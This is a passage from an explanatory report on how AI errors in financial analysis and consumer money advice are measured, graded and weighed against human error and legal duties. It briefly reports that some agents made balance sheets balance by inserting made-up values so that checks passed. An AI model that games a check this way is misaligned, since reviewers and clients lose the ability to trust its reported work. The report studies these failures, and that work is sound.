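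These results also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back to it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 88.79 in Codex and 71.27 in WorkBuddy. Claude Opus 5.5 made no tool calls in 56.5% of its answers in Codex, compared with 5.7% in Pi. Poeltl and colleagues found that the same model's pass rate varied drastically between products, although its numerical accuracy varied less. A bank that buys a finished product should therefore test that product, because a leaderboard score for the underlying model, obtained with different software, is weak evidence of how the product will perform.

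### Partial credit and all-pass

The best scores on these tests range from 2% to about 90%, and most of that range comes from the scoring rules.

| Test | What the agent delivers | Partial-credit score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent v2 (October) | Written answer | 65.4% | 55.8%, every check |
| Excel Modeling Benchmark v1.0 (October) | Workbook | 76.7% | not published |
| MBABench-2.0 (October) | Workbook | 90.1% | 16%, all answers right and few other faults |
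| BankerToolBench (April) | Workbooks, slides and reports | about 58% | 2%, every critical check |
| AgenticFinBench (November) | Written answer | 89.2% | not published |

*Scores of leading models. For MBABench-2.0, the partial-credit score belongs to Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and the pass rate to GPT-6 Astra in Codex.*

A partial-credit score is hard to interpret without knowing what a useless answer would get. On MBABench-2.0, an agent that returned the input workbook unchanged would score around 50%, because many of the criteria concern layout and the original file already meets them. A score of 90% is therefore much less impressive than it looks. The dealbreakers in Finance Agent v2 prevent this kind of inflation, because an answer with the wrong central figure gets no credit for being well organized.

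All-pass scores have the opposite problem: they become harsher as the rubric grows. Small error rates compound over many checks, as they do over an agent's steps. A file with a 99% chance of passing each check passes all 150 only about 22% of the time. Grading errors lower the pass rate further. The judge in MBABench-2.0 wrongly reports a fault on about 1.8% of the criteria that a workbook meets, so it would pass a perfect workbook on all 109 judged criteria only about 14% of the time. Poeltl and colleagues therefore allow a few violations, with a limit for each level of importance, which raises a perfect workbook's chance of passing to 94.6%.

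The right scoring rule depends on what happens to the file next. An analyst who intends to finish a draft can use it if it meets most of the checks and its faults are easy to find. If nobody will correct the file before a client sees it, the strict score applies.

### Objections to the tests

Vals has published only 27 of its 927 questions about filings and one of its 103 modeling tasks. a16z's *Investing in Vals*, an announcement by a venture capital firm that backs the company, presents the private test sets and limited runs as protection against contamination and gaming. This is a good reason for secrecy, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking most of the answer keys.

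In one published example, the question was whether the health insurer Centene had to pay its policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025. American insurers owe rebates if they spend too small a share of premiums on medical care. The model answered that the company as a whole was above the threshold in both years, but that rebates depend on results in each state, and that a Centene subsidiary had paid $87.5 million to customers in Missouri in 2025. According to the rubric, the company owed no rebate in either year, so the answer failed the checks for both years and scored 60%. If the model's facts are right, its answer was more accurate than the rubric, and the score understates its quality.

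Other rubric items reflect house style. One BankerToolBench deck lost points for using Netflix's red as an accent color where the rubric called for the bank's blue. Lau and colleagues found that scores rose when they added the relevant banking conventions and formatting rules to the request, although incorrect financial logic and broken formulas remained. Part of the low scores therefore comes from expectations the agent had no way of knowing. Poeltl and colleagues avoid much of this problem by giving every agent the house style in advance.

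A different weakness of public tests is that developers can train on them. When Lau and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen 3 4B, on 80 of their tasks, its score on the other 20 rose from 1% to 13%. They saw no sign that it had learned to trick the grader, but the gain may not carry over to a bank with different templates. They have kept further tasks private to detect such overfitting. Vals's private test has a milder version of the problem, because Vals sells licenses to 450 questions with the same mix of topics and difficulty as the hidden test, and laboratories that buy them can train models on very similar material.

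Most of the organizations behind these tests also have money at stake. Vals sells access to evaluations. Handshake AI, which funded BankerToolBench and employs most of its authors, supplies AI companies with training data made by experts. The paper concludes that models could improve significantly with more training on banking data. OpenAI and Anthropic supported MBABench-2.0, on which their own models did best. These businesses have reasons to publish tests that look difficult and important. It helps that Handshake AI has released its tasks and grading software, and that Poeltl and colleagues have released theirs along with the correct solutions. Poeltl and colleagues also had a Claude model regrade work that an OpenAI model had judged, and the gap between the leading OpenAI agent and a Claude agent barely changed. The tests come from groups with different interests, and nearly all show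 that models do worse on tasks with more linked steps.

The tests also leave out most of the conversation that is part of real work. A junior banker who is unsure which year's revenue to use can ask, and a senior banker who dislikes a draft sends it back with comments. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark has no teamwork or changing instructions, and that it mostly reflects American practice. Nobody corrects an agent that misreads an instruction in these tests, so agents probably do worse than they would with an attentive colleague, particularly on MBABench-2.0, where misreading was the most common cause of wrong answers.

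## Which errors matter in financial analysis

An error rate counts every wrong answer equally, however severe. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, asked each of 21 models 10,000 factual questions and scored the answers from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident invention). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both had an error rate of 58.6%. Toward the severe end of the scale, the number of errors fell with each extra point of severity to about a thirteenth for Ministral-14B, but only to between a quarter and a fifth for DeepSeek-V3.2.

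Finance was one of eight fields in the test, and some questions were designed to make models invent things, so 58.6% is not an estimate of how often models err in financial work. Wang also left out reasoning models and the leading commercial models. Still, 31 of the 210 pairs of models had similar error rates but errors of clearly different severity when language models scored the answers, and 85 pairs did when people scored them.

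### Sorting errors by their consequences

Size is the easiest property of an error to measure. If a filing gives revenue of $4,213 million and a model writes $4.2 billion, the answer is 0.3% off. Unit errors are much larger. In one task from *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of long professional assignments, a data screen shows a share price in South African cents. Reading it as rand makes the price 100 times too high and overstates a position worth about $0.26 million by about $25.7 million.

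Where an error falls also matters. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) provides grading rubrics for 25 financial modeling tasks. In the rubric for a leveraged buyout, exact historical figures earn 50 points. Rounding differences in minor lines reduce that to 40, and a material error in a core line such as revenue reduces it to 10. A workbook that uses the wrong fiscal year gets zero for the whole task, because every forecast starts from the wrong base.

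Some errors are much easier to notice than others. If an agent adds $50 million of capital spending instead of subtracting it, cash flow comes out $100 million too high, and the balance sheet often stops balancing. A figure from the wrong fiscal year or the wrong company is harder to notice because it is a real number from a real filing and causes no such imbalance. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) describes a model that assessed Amadeus IT Group, a Spanish travel technology company, using the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a German staffing firm. A missed footnote is even harder to notice because nothing in the answer looks wrong.

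Using a second model as the reader only partly solves this. In *FinReasoning* (2026), models that checked financial reports found factual errors more easily than errors in terminology or logic. They were also better at explaining what was wrong than at writing a correct replacement.

Finally, it matters whether an error can be undone. A wrong growth rate in a draft may take an analyst an hour to fix, but the same rate could cost a buyer millions if it was used to set a signed purchase price. The *DAYJOB* task therefore requires the agent to recommend holding the reports back until someone corrects a wrong share price. The agent also fails if it holds the reports because of another share price that looks odd after a stock split but is correct.

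Together these distinctions give three severity classes:

- A *harmless* error would not change any decision.
- A *recoverable* error could change a decision, but someone would probably catch it in time.
- A *damaging* error could change a decision, and would probably go unnoticed or come to light too late to undo.

Whether an error is harmless, recoverable or damaging depends on the task as well as the error. The rounding difference above is harmless in most memos. A wrong sign is usually recoverable in a workbook with working checks. A wrong fiscal year or a missed footnote is often damaging, because a reviewer has no reason to look for it. An invented source can be damaging even if the number attached to it is right, as the Chinese brokerages found when they published notes containing data that nobody could trace.

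### Numeric tolerance and the tolerance sweep

Graders usually accept a numeric answer if it is close enough to the reference. With a relative band τ, an answer x passes against a reference y if

|x − y| / |y| ≤ τ.

Evaluations differ in how much error they accept. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test on old Treasury bulletins, requires strict correctness. *BLUEFIN* (Kundurthy, Na and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, generally allows 2% either way. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026), a study of vague financial queries, mainly uses a 5% band with a minimum of half a point. The minimum keeps the band from becoming too narrow when the true value is close to zero.

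The error tolerance can greatly change the pass rate on a question. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) includes a question on how much a Census Bureau account's net outlays grew between fiscal 1979 and 1980. The correct answer is 9.11%, and answers within about 0.05% of that figure are accepted. Of 30 attempts, 17 were right and 8 gave 9.13% because they relied on a printed subtotal that was $10,000 too low. The pass rate is 57%, but a 1% tolerance would also accept the 9.13% answers and raise it to at least 83%.

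A tolerance sweep rescores the same answers at several error bands, without running the models again. The method goes back at least to *GPT-3 Models are Few-Shot Financial Reasoners* (2023), which reports accuracy at every band from 1% to 200%. In a recent example, *CAUSALVERIFY* (2026), Zhang, Parra and colleagues asked seven models to write programs that estimate the effect of an event or policy from 100 artificial datasets. Of the 700 attempts, 426 produced a program that ran. The researchers then compared each program's estimate with that of a standard method on the same data.

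| Band | Running programs with a wrong or missing estimate | Claude Opus 4.6, correct out of 100 | GPT-5, correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10% | 27.2% | 72 | 64 |
| ±25% | 18.5% | 84 | 71 |
| ±50% | 15.5% | 88 | 72 |
| ±75% | 14.3% | 88 | 72 |
| ±100% | 14.1% | 88 | 72 |

With an error tolerance of 10%, 116 programs fail, and 60 of them still fail when the tolerance is raised to 100%. The other 56 gave estimates that were off by between 10% and 100% of the effect. Of the 60, 26 gave no usable estimate and 34 missed by more than the size of the effect. Those 34 include every estimate with the wrong sign, since an estimate on the other side of zero is always off by more than 100%.

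The failure rate levels off as the tolerance band widens, which shows that most of the remaining errors are large. If it kept falling, more of them would be near misses.

The seven models ranked the same at every error band, so Zhang and colleagues' default of 50% was good enough for comparing them. It would be far too loose for a valuation, where an estimate of $1.5 billion would count as correct for a company worth $1 billion. Rankings do depend on the band in *PlotPick* (2026), which compares systems that read numbers off charts. On one of its test sets, how the two strongest general models ranked against a specialized program depended on using a 5% band. The researchers had chosen that band after seeing results, which is a good reason to publish the scores at every band.

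The choice of reference answer can affect the measured error rate more than the width of the tolerance band. After collecting most of the outputs, Zhang and colleagues changed both the reference estimate and the way they read a result out of a program's output. The share of programs that ran but were counted as wrong fell from 56.1% to 15.5%, a bigger change than the one between the tightest and loosest bands.

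A tolerance band cannot show whether a model answered the right question. In one case from *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, the figure for a different plan of the same Indian mutual fund was 0.75 points from the correct one, just outside the 0.74-point band. The researchers had to score that item by the label the model gave its figure. The problem is worse with slow-growing companies. If revenue rose from $10.0 billion to $10.2 billion, last year's figure is within 2% of this year's, and a grader with a 2% band would accept the figure for the wrong fiscal year.

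### Materiality in accounting

Accountants had to decide which errors matter long before anyone evaluated language models. They call a misstatement material if correcting it would probably have changed the judgment of a reasonable person relying on the accounts. Many companies and auditors used a rule of thumb that an error under 5% was not material unless it involved something egregious, such as self-dealing.

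In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission accepted this rule's 5% threshold as a first step but wrote that relying on it alone "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law." In their example, a company overstated its earnings per share by 4%, or two cents, so it earned 50 cents and reported 52. If analysts had expected 51 cents, the error would have made the company appear to beat their forecast when it had missed it.

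The bulletin lists other ways in which a small error can be material. The error may turn a loss into a profit, hide a change in a trend, affect a part of the business that management has called important, keep a company within its loan covenants, or trigger a bonus for executives. Auditors must consider each error alone and then all of them together. They can't let errors cancel out. If revenue is materially overstated, the accounts are misleading even if an equal overstatement of expenses leaves profit correct.

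Much of this also applies to model errors, including the focus on the reader's decision. Suppose a lender allows a company to borrow up to 4 times its EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization). The company owes $400 million and has EBITDA of $98 million, so its ratio is 4.08, which breaches the limit. A model that reports EBITDA of $101 million is only 3% off, but the ratio becomes 3.96 and the company appears to be within the limit.

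The SEC staff also quote an accounting standard that allows larger deviations in amounts that are harder to measure precisely. For example, a company can measure what it owes its suppliers much more exactly than what it may lose in a lawsuit. By the same reasoning, a forecast should be allowed a wide margin of error, and a figure copied from a filing should be allowed only rounding differences. A copied figure that is 3% off probably came from the wrong row, year or document, and the next figure from that source may be off by much more.

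Other parts of the doctrine are harder to apply to language models. Accountants judge the materiality of errors they have already found, whereas someone reading a model's answer doesn't know whether it contains one. A firm can therefore use materiality to classify the errors it finds in a test sample, but an analyst can't use it to decide whether to trust a particular answer. The bulletin's test is also based on a reasonable investor looking at a whole set of accounts, but an internal memo may have one reader and one purpose. A 2% error that is irrelevant to a first screening could decide a bid.

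Errors also differ in intent. The SEC staff treat small deliberate misstatements as potentially unlawful but are lenient about insignificant slips in routine systems. Most model errors resemble the routine slips. Invented sources fit neither category, because nobody meant to deceive, but the reader can't rely on anything else in the document without checking it.

### How errors build up over many steps

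If an agent's errors are roughly independent, its chance of getting all n steps right is about pⁿ, where p is its chance of getting each step right. At 99% accuracy per step, which would be excellent on an exam, it completes a 50-step workbook without error about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605), so about two workbooks in five contain at least one mistake. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the share of error-free workbooks rises to about 95% (0.999⁵⁰ = 0.951).

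The share of workbooks without errors depends on how the errors are distributed as well as on the accuracy per step. Suppose 100 workbooks have 50 steps each and 99% of all steps are right, which leaves 50 wrong steps. The number of error-free workbooks is 50 if each wrong step falls in a different workbook and 99 if they all fall in the same one. If errors are independent, about 60 workbooks are error-free on average, which is near the bottom of that range.

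In financial models, errors tend to cluster because later steps use earlier results. As a result, more files are error-free than the simple formula predicts, but the rest contain more errors. The formula can also predict too many error-free files, because long tasks often have harder steps as well as more steps. In *MBABench*, the forerunner of MBABench-2.0, Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026) found that the best agent's score fell from 92.4 on easy tasks to 72.6 on medium-hard ones.

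Sometimes a wrong step leaves the result unchanged. One agent in the same study had to add up four quarters of a company's EBITDA and chose the wrong four, but the quarters were so similar that it still got the expected number. A grader checking only the answer would have passed the workbook, although the same mistake could produce a wrong figure if the quarters differed more.

Checks between steps can greatly reduce errors. If a check after each step catches and fixes 90% of errors, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the share of error-free 50-step chains rises from 60% to 95%. Checking less often can work nearly as well. If a reviewer checks the work after every ten steps and repairs 90% of the faulty blocks, the share of error-free chains is still about 95%.

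Checking a step works only if the check can detect the errors made in that step. Krumdick and colleagues found that some agents made a balance sheet balance by inserting implausible, made-up values, so the check passed because of a new error. Asking a model to look again is not reliable either. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, models told to revise their errors often gave confident corrections that preserved the original mistake. Better checks use information from outside the step being checked. In the Census Bureau example, adding up the rows of the account exposes the faulty subtotal.

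Checking only the first step is not enough. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues had nine models write an analysis plan and then carry it out. Replacing each model's plan with a reference plan, which also set some technical conventions, raised the success rate from 15.0% to 51.5%, but nearly half of the runs still failed. The size of the gain is uncertain because Claude models helped build the reference plans, and the two Claude models in the test did best with them. Without those two models, the success rate rose from 9.3% to 39.4%.

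### How often people make mistakes

Analysts make spreadsheet errors too. Kundurthy and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Powell and colleagues that audited 50 working spreadsheets and found 117 errors, or between 0.8% and 1.8% of all cells with formulas. Some of these errors had effects of up to $100 million. Kundurthy and colleagues also mention a formula error that contributed to JPMorgan's "London Whale" trading loss of more than $6 billion. The audit is old and was not limited to finance, and the true error rate may be higher because auditors miss some errors.

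Forecasts need a different baseline because an analyst can do everything right and still get next year's earnings wrong, for example if a factory burns down. A fair test compares a model's forecasts with those that analysts made on the same date with the same information, and counts mistakes in the analysis separately.

FrontierFinance compares people and language models most directly. Finance professionals with two to five years of experience built ten of its financial models from scratch, using the same instructions and rubrics as the agents. They took 18.3 hours on average, while the agents took less than one hour.

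| | Average score | Lowest score | Files that needed rebuilding from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 77.2% | 67.6% | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.9% | 49.2% | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.8% | 35.3% | 6 of 10 |

GPT-5.4 scored higher than the person on three of the ten tasks. The larger difference was in the worst files, where the person's was much better than either agent's. A manager who plans around a typical result would be less far off when relying on a person.

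The kinds of mistakes also differed. The people's workbooks were mechanically sound, but some of their forecasts were simplistic, such as a flat growth rate without a clear reason, which a reviewer can see and question. The agents linked forecasts to the wrong periods, replaced formulas with fixed values and placed made-up numbers among correct ones. One agent rebuilt a standard Excel feature using about 88 hidden rows with labels in white text. By the severity classes, more of the agents' errors were probably damaging.

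The comparison covered only ten tasks, and a finance expert graded the professionals' files while trained data annotators graded the agents'. The professionals also worked without their usual plug-ins, which probably slowed them down. Stronger agents have since been released, so the gap in scores may have closed. It is less clear whether the gap in visibility has closed, since the newest agents on MBABench-2.0 still built unreliable error checks.

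### Two standards for an acceptable error rate

A firm could require a model to be as good as a competent analyst. This is an attractive standard because firms already accept that analysts make mistakes and have reviews designed to catch them. A bank that demanded perfection from models while accepting errors in one formula out of a hundred from its staff might end up with more errors overall. To apply the standard, though, a firm has to measure its own analysts on the same tasks and with the same graders.

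Different analysts tend to make different mistakes, but a model used across a firm can make the same mistake everywhere at once. This problem grows as more analysts use the model. Suppose 100 analysts each have a 1% chance of misreading a new kind of disclosure. On average one of them gets it wrong, and a colleague may well notice the disagreement. If all 100 rely on one model with the same 1% chance of error, usually nobody gets it wrong, but one time in a hundred everybody does, and there is no disagreement to notice.

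The same effect shows up when a firm adds up many estimates. If n valuations have errors with standard deviation σ, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, then the error of their average has standard deviation

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the errors in 100 valuations each have a standard deviation of 5%, the average is typically off by about 0.5% when the errors are independent, 2.3% when their correlation is only 0.2, and 5% when they are perfectly shared. As errors become correlated, a large portfolio quickly loses most of its protection against individual mistakes.

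Some evidence suggests that model errors cluster. Eight of the 13 failed attempts at the Census Bureau question gave the same wrong answer. Changing vendor may not help much. In an early version of Zhang and colleagues' test, models from two companies returned the same wrong estimate, 5.075 instead of 1.428, because both had applied the same software routine to incomplete data. On the CFA-style questions, 17 models sometimes all chose the same wrong option. People also share errors, because they attend the same courses and reuse the same templates. A tired analyst would probably have trusted the printed subtotal too.

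The alternative is an absolute ceiling, a maximum rate for a given kind of error that doesn't depend on how often people make it. This deals better with shared errors, because the firm can set the ceiling according to what it could survive. But nobody can reach zero errors, and a ceiling set without regard to the human rate may rule out a model that would have been an improvement over people.

For harmless and recoverable errors, it is enough for a model to match a competent analyst, provided that reviewers can keep up with the larger volume of work. Damaging errors also need a ceiling, particularly where many people will rely on the same output. How low the ceiling should be depends partly on what the errors cost in dollars.

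### Tolerance by task

The table applies these distinctions to common kinds of analysis. The ratings are judgments that assume no one reviews the model's output, so a firm with good checks could raise some of them.

| Task | Deviation that is usually harmless | Errors to guard against | Tolerance and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for relevant documents | Some irrelevant results | Leaving out the one document that matters | High for irrelevant results, which an analyst discards at once; low for omissions, which nobody sees |
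| Copying a reported figure | Rounding | Wrong year, company or unit | Medium if each figure links to its page; low if it goes straight into a model, where later steps hide it |
| Checking loan covenants | Almost none near the limit | Wrong definition or wrong side of the limit | Low, because a 3% error can turn a breach into compliance |
| Summarizing a filing | Wording and order | Missed footnote, right number with the wrong label | Low for omissions, since the reader is relying on the summary instead of the filing |
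| Drafting a valuation model | About 2%, given the same assumptions | Wrong base year, wrong sign, fixed values in place of formulas | Medium while a colleague is still reviewing it; low once a price leaves the firm, because the firm may be unable to take it back |
| Forecasting earnings | Misses no larger than a competent analyst's | Faulty arithmetic, invented evidence | High for misses, since the future can't be known exactly; low for mistakes in the work |
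| Screening hundreds of companies | Scattered misreadings | The same misreading repeated across the list | Medium for scattered errors, which partly average out; low for shared ones, which do not |
| Publishing a research note | Rounding | Invented source, untraceable data | Close to zero, because most readers can't check the note and may trade before a correction appears |

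## Errors in advice to clients

Someone who asks a chatbot when to start drawing a pension usually can't check the answer, as an analyst could, and the right answer may depend on a personal fact that the chatbot doesn't account for. Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice* gives the example of Suzy, who asks when to claim Social Security, the American state pension, and how much of her retirement savings to convert to another kind of account. The chatbot tells her to claim now and names an amount. Its answer may not reflect that her spouse is younger and in poor health, which can change the best age to claim, or that the conversion would raise her premiums for Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, two years later. Suzy may never find out about these omissions.

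A client may be unable to undo a decision based on bad advice. If she withdraws pension money because a chatbot gave the wrong tax threshold, she usually still owes the tax. Errors in debt advice can leave even less time for a correction, because a household that follows advice to pay off a credit card before the rent may lose its home.

Clients often don't know which facts to mention. Which?, a British consumer organisation, asked several chatbots about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without saying that the question came from the UK. ChatGPT and Gemini answered that insurers look back 60 to 180 days, but British insurers generally want to know about at least the past two to five years. A British traveller who relied on that answer could leave out a condition and have a claim refused.

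### Saturn's test of 18 models

In September 2026 Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers, published *Artificial Authority* (2026), a test of how well general-purpose models answer consumers' questions about money. Saturn put 121 questions on pensions, tax, debt, savings and other subjects to 18 models, including free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. It asked each question five times to check consistency, which produced more than 10,000 answers. On average, 57% of the answers failed. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that this average covers 17 models, because Saturn excluded one that had been retired.

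An answer could fail without containing a false statement. Saturn set criteria for each question and failed any answer that contained a factual error or left out a required figure, rule, warning, deadline or other key point, according to Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time*. Under this all-pass scoring, 57% is the share of answers that were wrong or incomplete.

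| | Failed answers, all questions | Failed answers, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 current models | 57% | 88% |
| Free models | 63% | 93% |
| Paid models | 49% | not reported |
| Best model, Claude Opus 5 (reasoning) | 39% | 67% |
| Worst model, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82% | 99% |

The hard questions were cases with several parts, where tax rules interacted and the answer needed precise figures. The easiest questions needed only general financial knowledge and no calculation, but the models failed 46% of them.

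The strict scoring partly explains these rates. Suppose every question had five required points and a model got each one right independently of the others. A model that passed 43% of the questions would get about 84.5% of the points right (0.845⁵ = 0.43), and one that passed 12% would get about 65% right (0.65⁵ = 0.12). The strict rule still makes sense for advice, because a client who has never heard of a deadline can't notice that the answer leaves it out.

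Most of the failures were omissions. Randall reports that 37.1% of them were answers incomplete in ways the other categories didn't cover, and that another 18.4% lacked a required figure, limit or deadline. Invented rules made up 6.1% and out-of-date rules 2.3%. If Saturn counted each failure once, about 32% of all answers failed because something was missing and about 25% failed for other reasons, including about 3.5% that failed because of an invented rule. Invented rules are the most worrying, because the models gave wrong answers in the same fluent, authoritative tone as right ones.

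In one of the costliest errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 got a pension tax rule wrong, and a saver who followed its answer could have faced a £17,500 charge from HM Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. Claude also said that a graduate moving abroad could stop repaying a student loan. No such rule exists, and the graduate could have ended up with higher monthly repayments. A Gemini model told a borrower that a mortgage payment holiday would not damage their credit score, although it can.

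Models also advised people in debt to pay off the debts with the highest interest rates first. This is the usual textbook answer because it minimises total interest, and it might well be marked correct in an exam. But it is dangerous for someone who is behind on rent or council tax, since missing those payments can lead to eviction, visits from bailiffs or legal action.

Gemini 3.1 Pro led on the CFA-style questions of *FinExam-10K* but was the second-worst model in Saturn's test, where 73% of its answers failed. Saturn's questions required complete answers that followed British rules.

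Saturn has a commercial interest in these results. More than 750 advice firms use its products, and general chatbots compete with those firms for clients. Saturn's chief executive, Amal Jolly, used the findings to argue that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, should regulate AI. Neither Randall nor Actuarial Post reports how human advisers or Saturn's own software did on the same questions. Without those scores, a reader can't tell how much the failures are due to the models and how much to Saturn's criteria.

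The differences between similar models are also uncertain. The margin of error around the best model's 39% is about 4 points if its five answers to each question were independent, and about 9 points if they were always the same. The gap between the best model and the worst is far too large to be due to chance, and a client who uses a free model is likely to get worse answers than one who uses a paid model.

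### Whether the advice fits the client

Two academics at the University of Canberra looked at a different kind of error, in which the facts may be right but the advice doesn't suit the person. They ran invented cases through ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, five times each, in private browser windows. Stuff's *Ever used or thought of using artificial intelligence (AI) for financial advice?* describes three of the cases: a 22-year-old graduate saving for a home deposit while living costs were rising, a single parent on a modest income whose cousin had recommended cryptocurrency, and a pregnant woman who was planning her maternity leave and whose partner did not share money with her.

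According to the pregnant woman's prompt, the couple kept their finances separate, but ChatGPT and Perplexity assumed that her partner would help with household expenses after the birth. A budget built on that assumption would fall short when her income was lowest. The models advised the single parent to be cautious about cryptocurrency, but ChatGPT then explained in detail how to invest in it and recommended coins for beginners. The academics say that a human adviser would first have asked about the parent's overall finances, goals and ability to bear losses.

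*What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2026), a peer-reviewed paper, found no pronounced bias in the models' answers, but found that they gave too little weight to the clients' vulnerability. Perplexity gave the least detail and most often told users to see a professional. The study is a close reading of a few cases, so it can't show how often such errors happen. The researchers also removed details such as income and location from the prompts to limit bias, so the models lacked some of the facts needed for good advice.

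When Which? asked five free chatbots how much it could borrow for a mortgage, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for both salary and deposit, while Gemini and Google's AI Overviews at first asked only for salary. Across 15 questions, Which? gave the chatbots between 58% and 67% for accuracy. These marks include partial credit, so they aren't comparable with Saturn's pass rates. The chatbots did best on simple questions, such as how equity release works. Their errors included a savings account that does not exist, capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024, and a referral to a pensions service that has closed.

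Google objected that 15 queries were not a representative sample, and OpenAI said that its own tests of ChatGPT with search switched on gave different results. Google's objection is a good reason to ignore the ranking of the five chatbots. It matters less for the individual errors, since inventing a savings account is a serious mistake however small the sample.

Advice can also vary widely without being wrong. Researchers asked several chatbots how much a hypothetical family of four should keep for emergencies, and the answers ranged from $19,500 to $37,500, according to the Star-Telegram. Part of that spread may come from the usual rule of thumb of keeping three to six months of expenses, which allows a twofold range. University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* says that the chatbots' advice was not necessarily incorrect. Still, the family's position after a job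 loss would depend heavily on which chatbot it had asked.

### Evidence that the advice is often sound

The most favorable evidence comes from *AI Financial Advice*, a study of saving and investing over a lifetime. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances and write requests for advice, and kept 952 of the responses. They then simulated people's lives year by year, with realistic pay, job losses and investment returns. At each age, they took a request from a respondent in a similar position, replaced the details with the simulated person's, and sent it to GPT-5.2. A second language model turned the written advice into amounts to save and invest, and the simulated person followed it.

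The advice would have improved on what most respondents were doing. Almost all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, whereas many respondents of all ages had little. Nearly all of them owned shares, mostly through diversified funds instead of individual stocks or cryptocurrency, and the proportion they held in shares fell after age 45. These patterns agree with standard economic theory, in which people build up savings while they work and keep their spending fairly steady throughout life. Choukhmane and colleagues found similar results with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

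The weaknesses appeared when circumstances changed. After a job loss, GPT-5.2 recommended sharp cuts in spending even to people with enough savings to avoid them. It let portfolios drift with the market instead of rebalancing them, and it advised retirees to draw down their savings too slowly. Stanford Graduate School of Business notes that the models often relied on rules of thumb, such as withdrawing 3% to 4% a year. A more detailed prompt that referred to lifetime planning made spending steadier but did not correct the failure to rebalance.

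What people wrote in their prompts also affected the advice. Average wealth at age 60 was about 5% higher when the simulation used only men's prompts than when it used only women's. Two-thirds of the gap between men and women in recommended holdings of diversified share funds came from differences in what they wrote. The rest appeared when the researchers changed only the stated gender in the prompts.

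These results are compatible with Saturn's, because Choukhmane and colleagues left out insurance, housing and managing debt, where Saturn found some of its most dangerous errors. Their method also keeps only the amounts to save, spend and invest, so an invented rule or a missing deadline in the text would often not affect the results. Together, the studies suggest that a general chatbot often points people in the right direction on saving and investing, but that many of its answers on tax, pensions and debt lack something the client needs.

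### The legal duties of advisers

In the United States, the duty owed to a client depends on who gives the advice. Brokers who recommend investments to retail customers must follow Regulation Best Interest, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2019. A broker must understand the product and have a reasonable basis for believing that it is in that customer's best interest, given facts such as age, finances, tax status, goals and tolerance for risk. The broker also can't put its own interests ahead of the customer's. FINRA's older suitability rule, which requires a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation suits the customer, still covers some recommendations outside that regulation. Investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty of care and loyalty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940.

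The FCA's rules similarly require a firm to find out about a client's knowledge and experience, finances and objectives before it makes a personal recommendation about an investment. If the firm can't get that information, it must not make the recommendation. Since 2023, the broader Consumer Duty has also required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm and monitor the results.

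None of these rules specifies an acceptable percentage of unsuitable recommendations. A regulator may still set a figure for some narrower purpose, but the general duties apply to each client separately. They require the firm to collect the relevant facts, understand the product and have good reasons for recommending it to that client.

Suppose a firm's software recommends pension investments to 10,000 clients, and 99.5% of the recommendations are suitable. The firm would comply with a rule that allowed 1% to be unsuitable, but under the existing duties each of the other 50 clients may have a valid complaint, for example if the software never asked about their other pensions. A client who received a careful, suitable recommendation has no valid complaint just because the investments lost money.

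Error rates still matter under such a duty. A firm that knew its software left out a tax warning in one answer out of ten would find it hard to argue that it had taken reasonable care. The Consumer Duty also requires firms to monitor results, which gives them a reason to measure such failures. A very low error rate is evidence that a firm's process works, but the firm must still ask clients the necessary questions.

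General chatbots mostly fall outside this system. Investment advice is a regulated activity in the European Union, and no publicly available AI tool was authorised to give it there in October 2025 (Euronews, 2025). In Britain, a client who gets bad advice from a regulated firm can complain and may receive compensation, but one who gets the same advice from a general chatbot currently has no such route. About 26% of British consumers trust tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, though few know that they would have no formal route to redress, according to *The Mills Review*, which the FCA commissioned (Mills, 2026). The review recommended that the FCA examine how consumers use these tools for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt within three to six months, according to Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services*.

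### The comparison with no advice

Only 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice, according to Mills. For most of the others, a chatbot doesn't replace a careful adviser, so a test that compares it with a perfect answer may set the wrong standard. Choukhmane and colleagues cite research showing that human advisers can also be expensive, give poor advice and have conflicts of interest. Choukhmane's co-author Tim de Silva told Stanford that AI is "not perfect, but it's better than the way many people make decisions."

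The argument is strongest where doing nothing is costly and a mistake is easy to reverse. Mills estimates that British savers keep £300 billion in accounts that pay little interest. If chatbots persuaded them to move it to accounts paying one percentage point more, they would earn an extra £3 billion a year, and a saver who chose a slightly worse account could switch again. Sarah Coles, head of personal finance at the investment platform AJ Bell, accepts that AI is useful for budgeting, basic research and finding excessive spending, according to 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times story.

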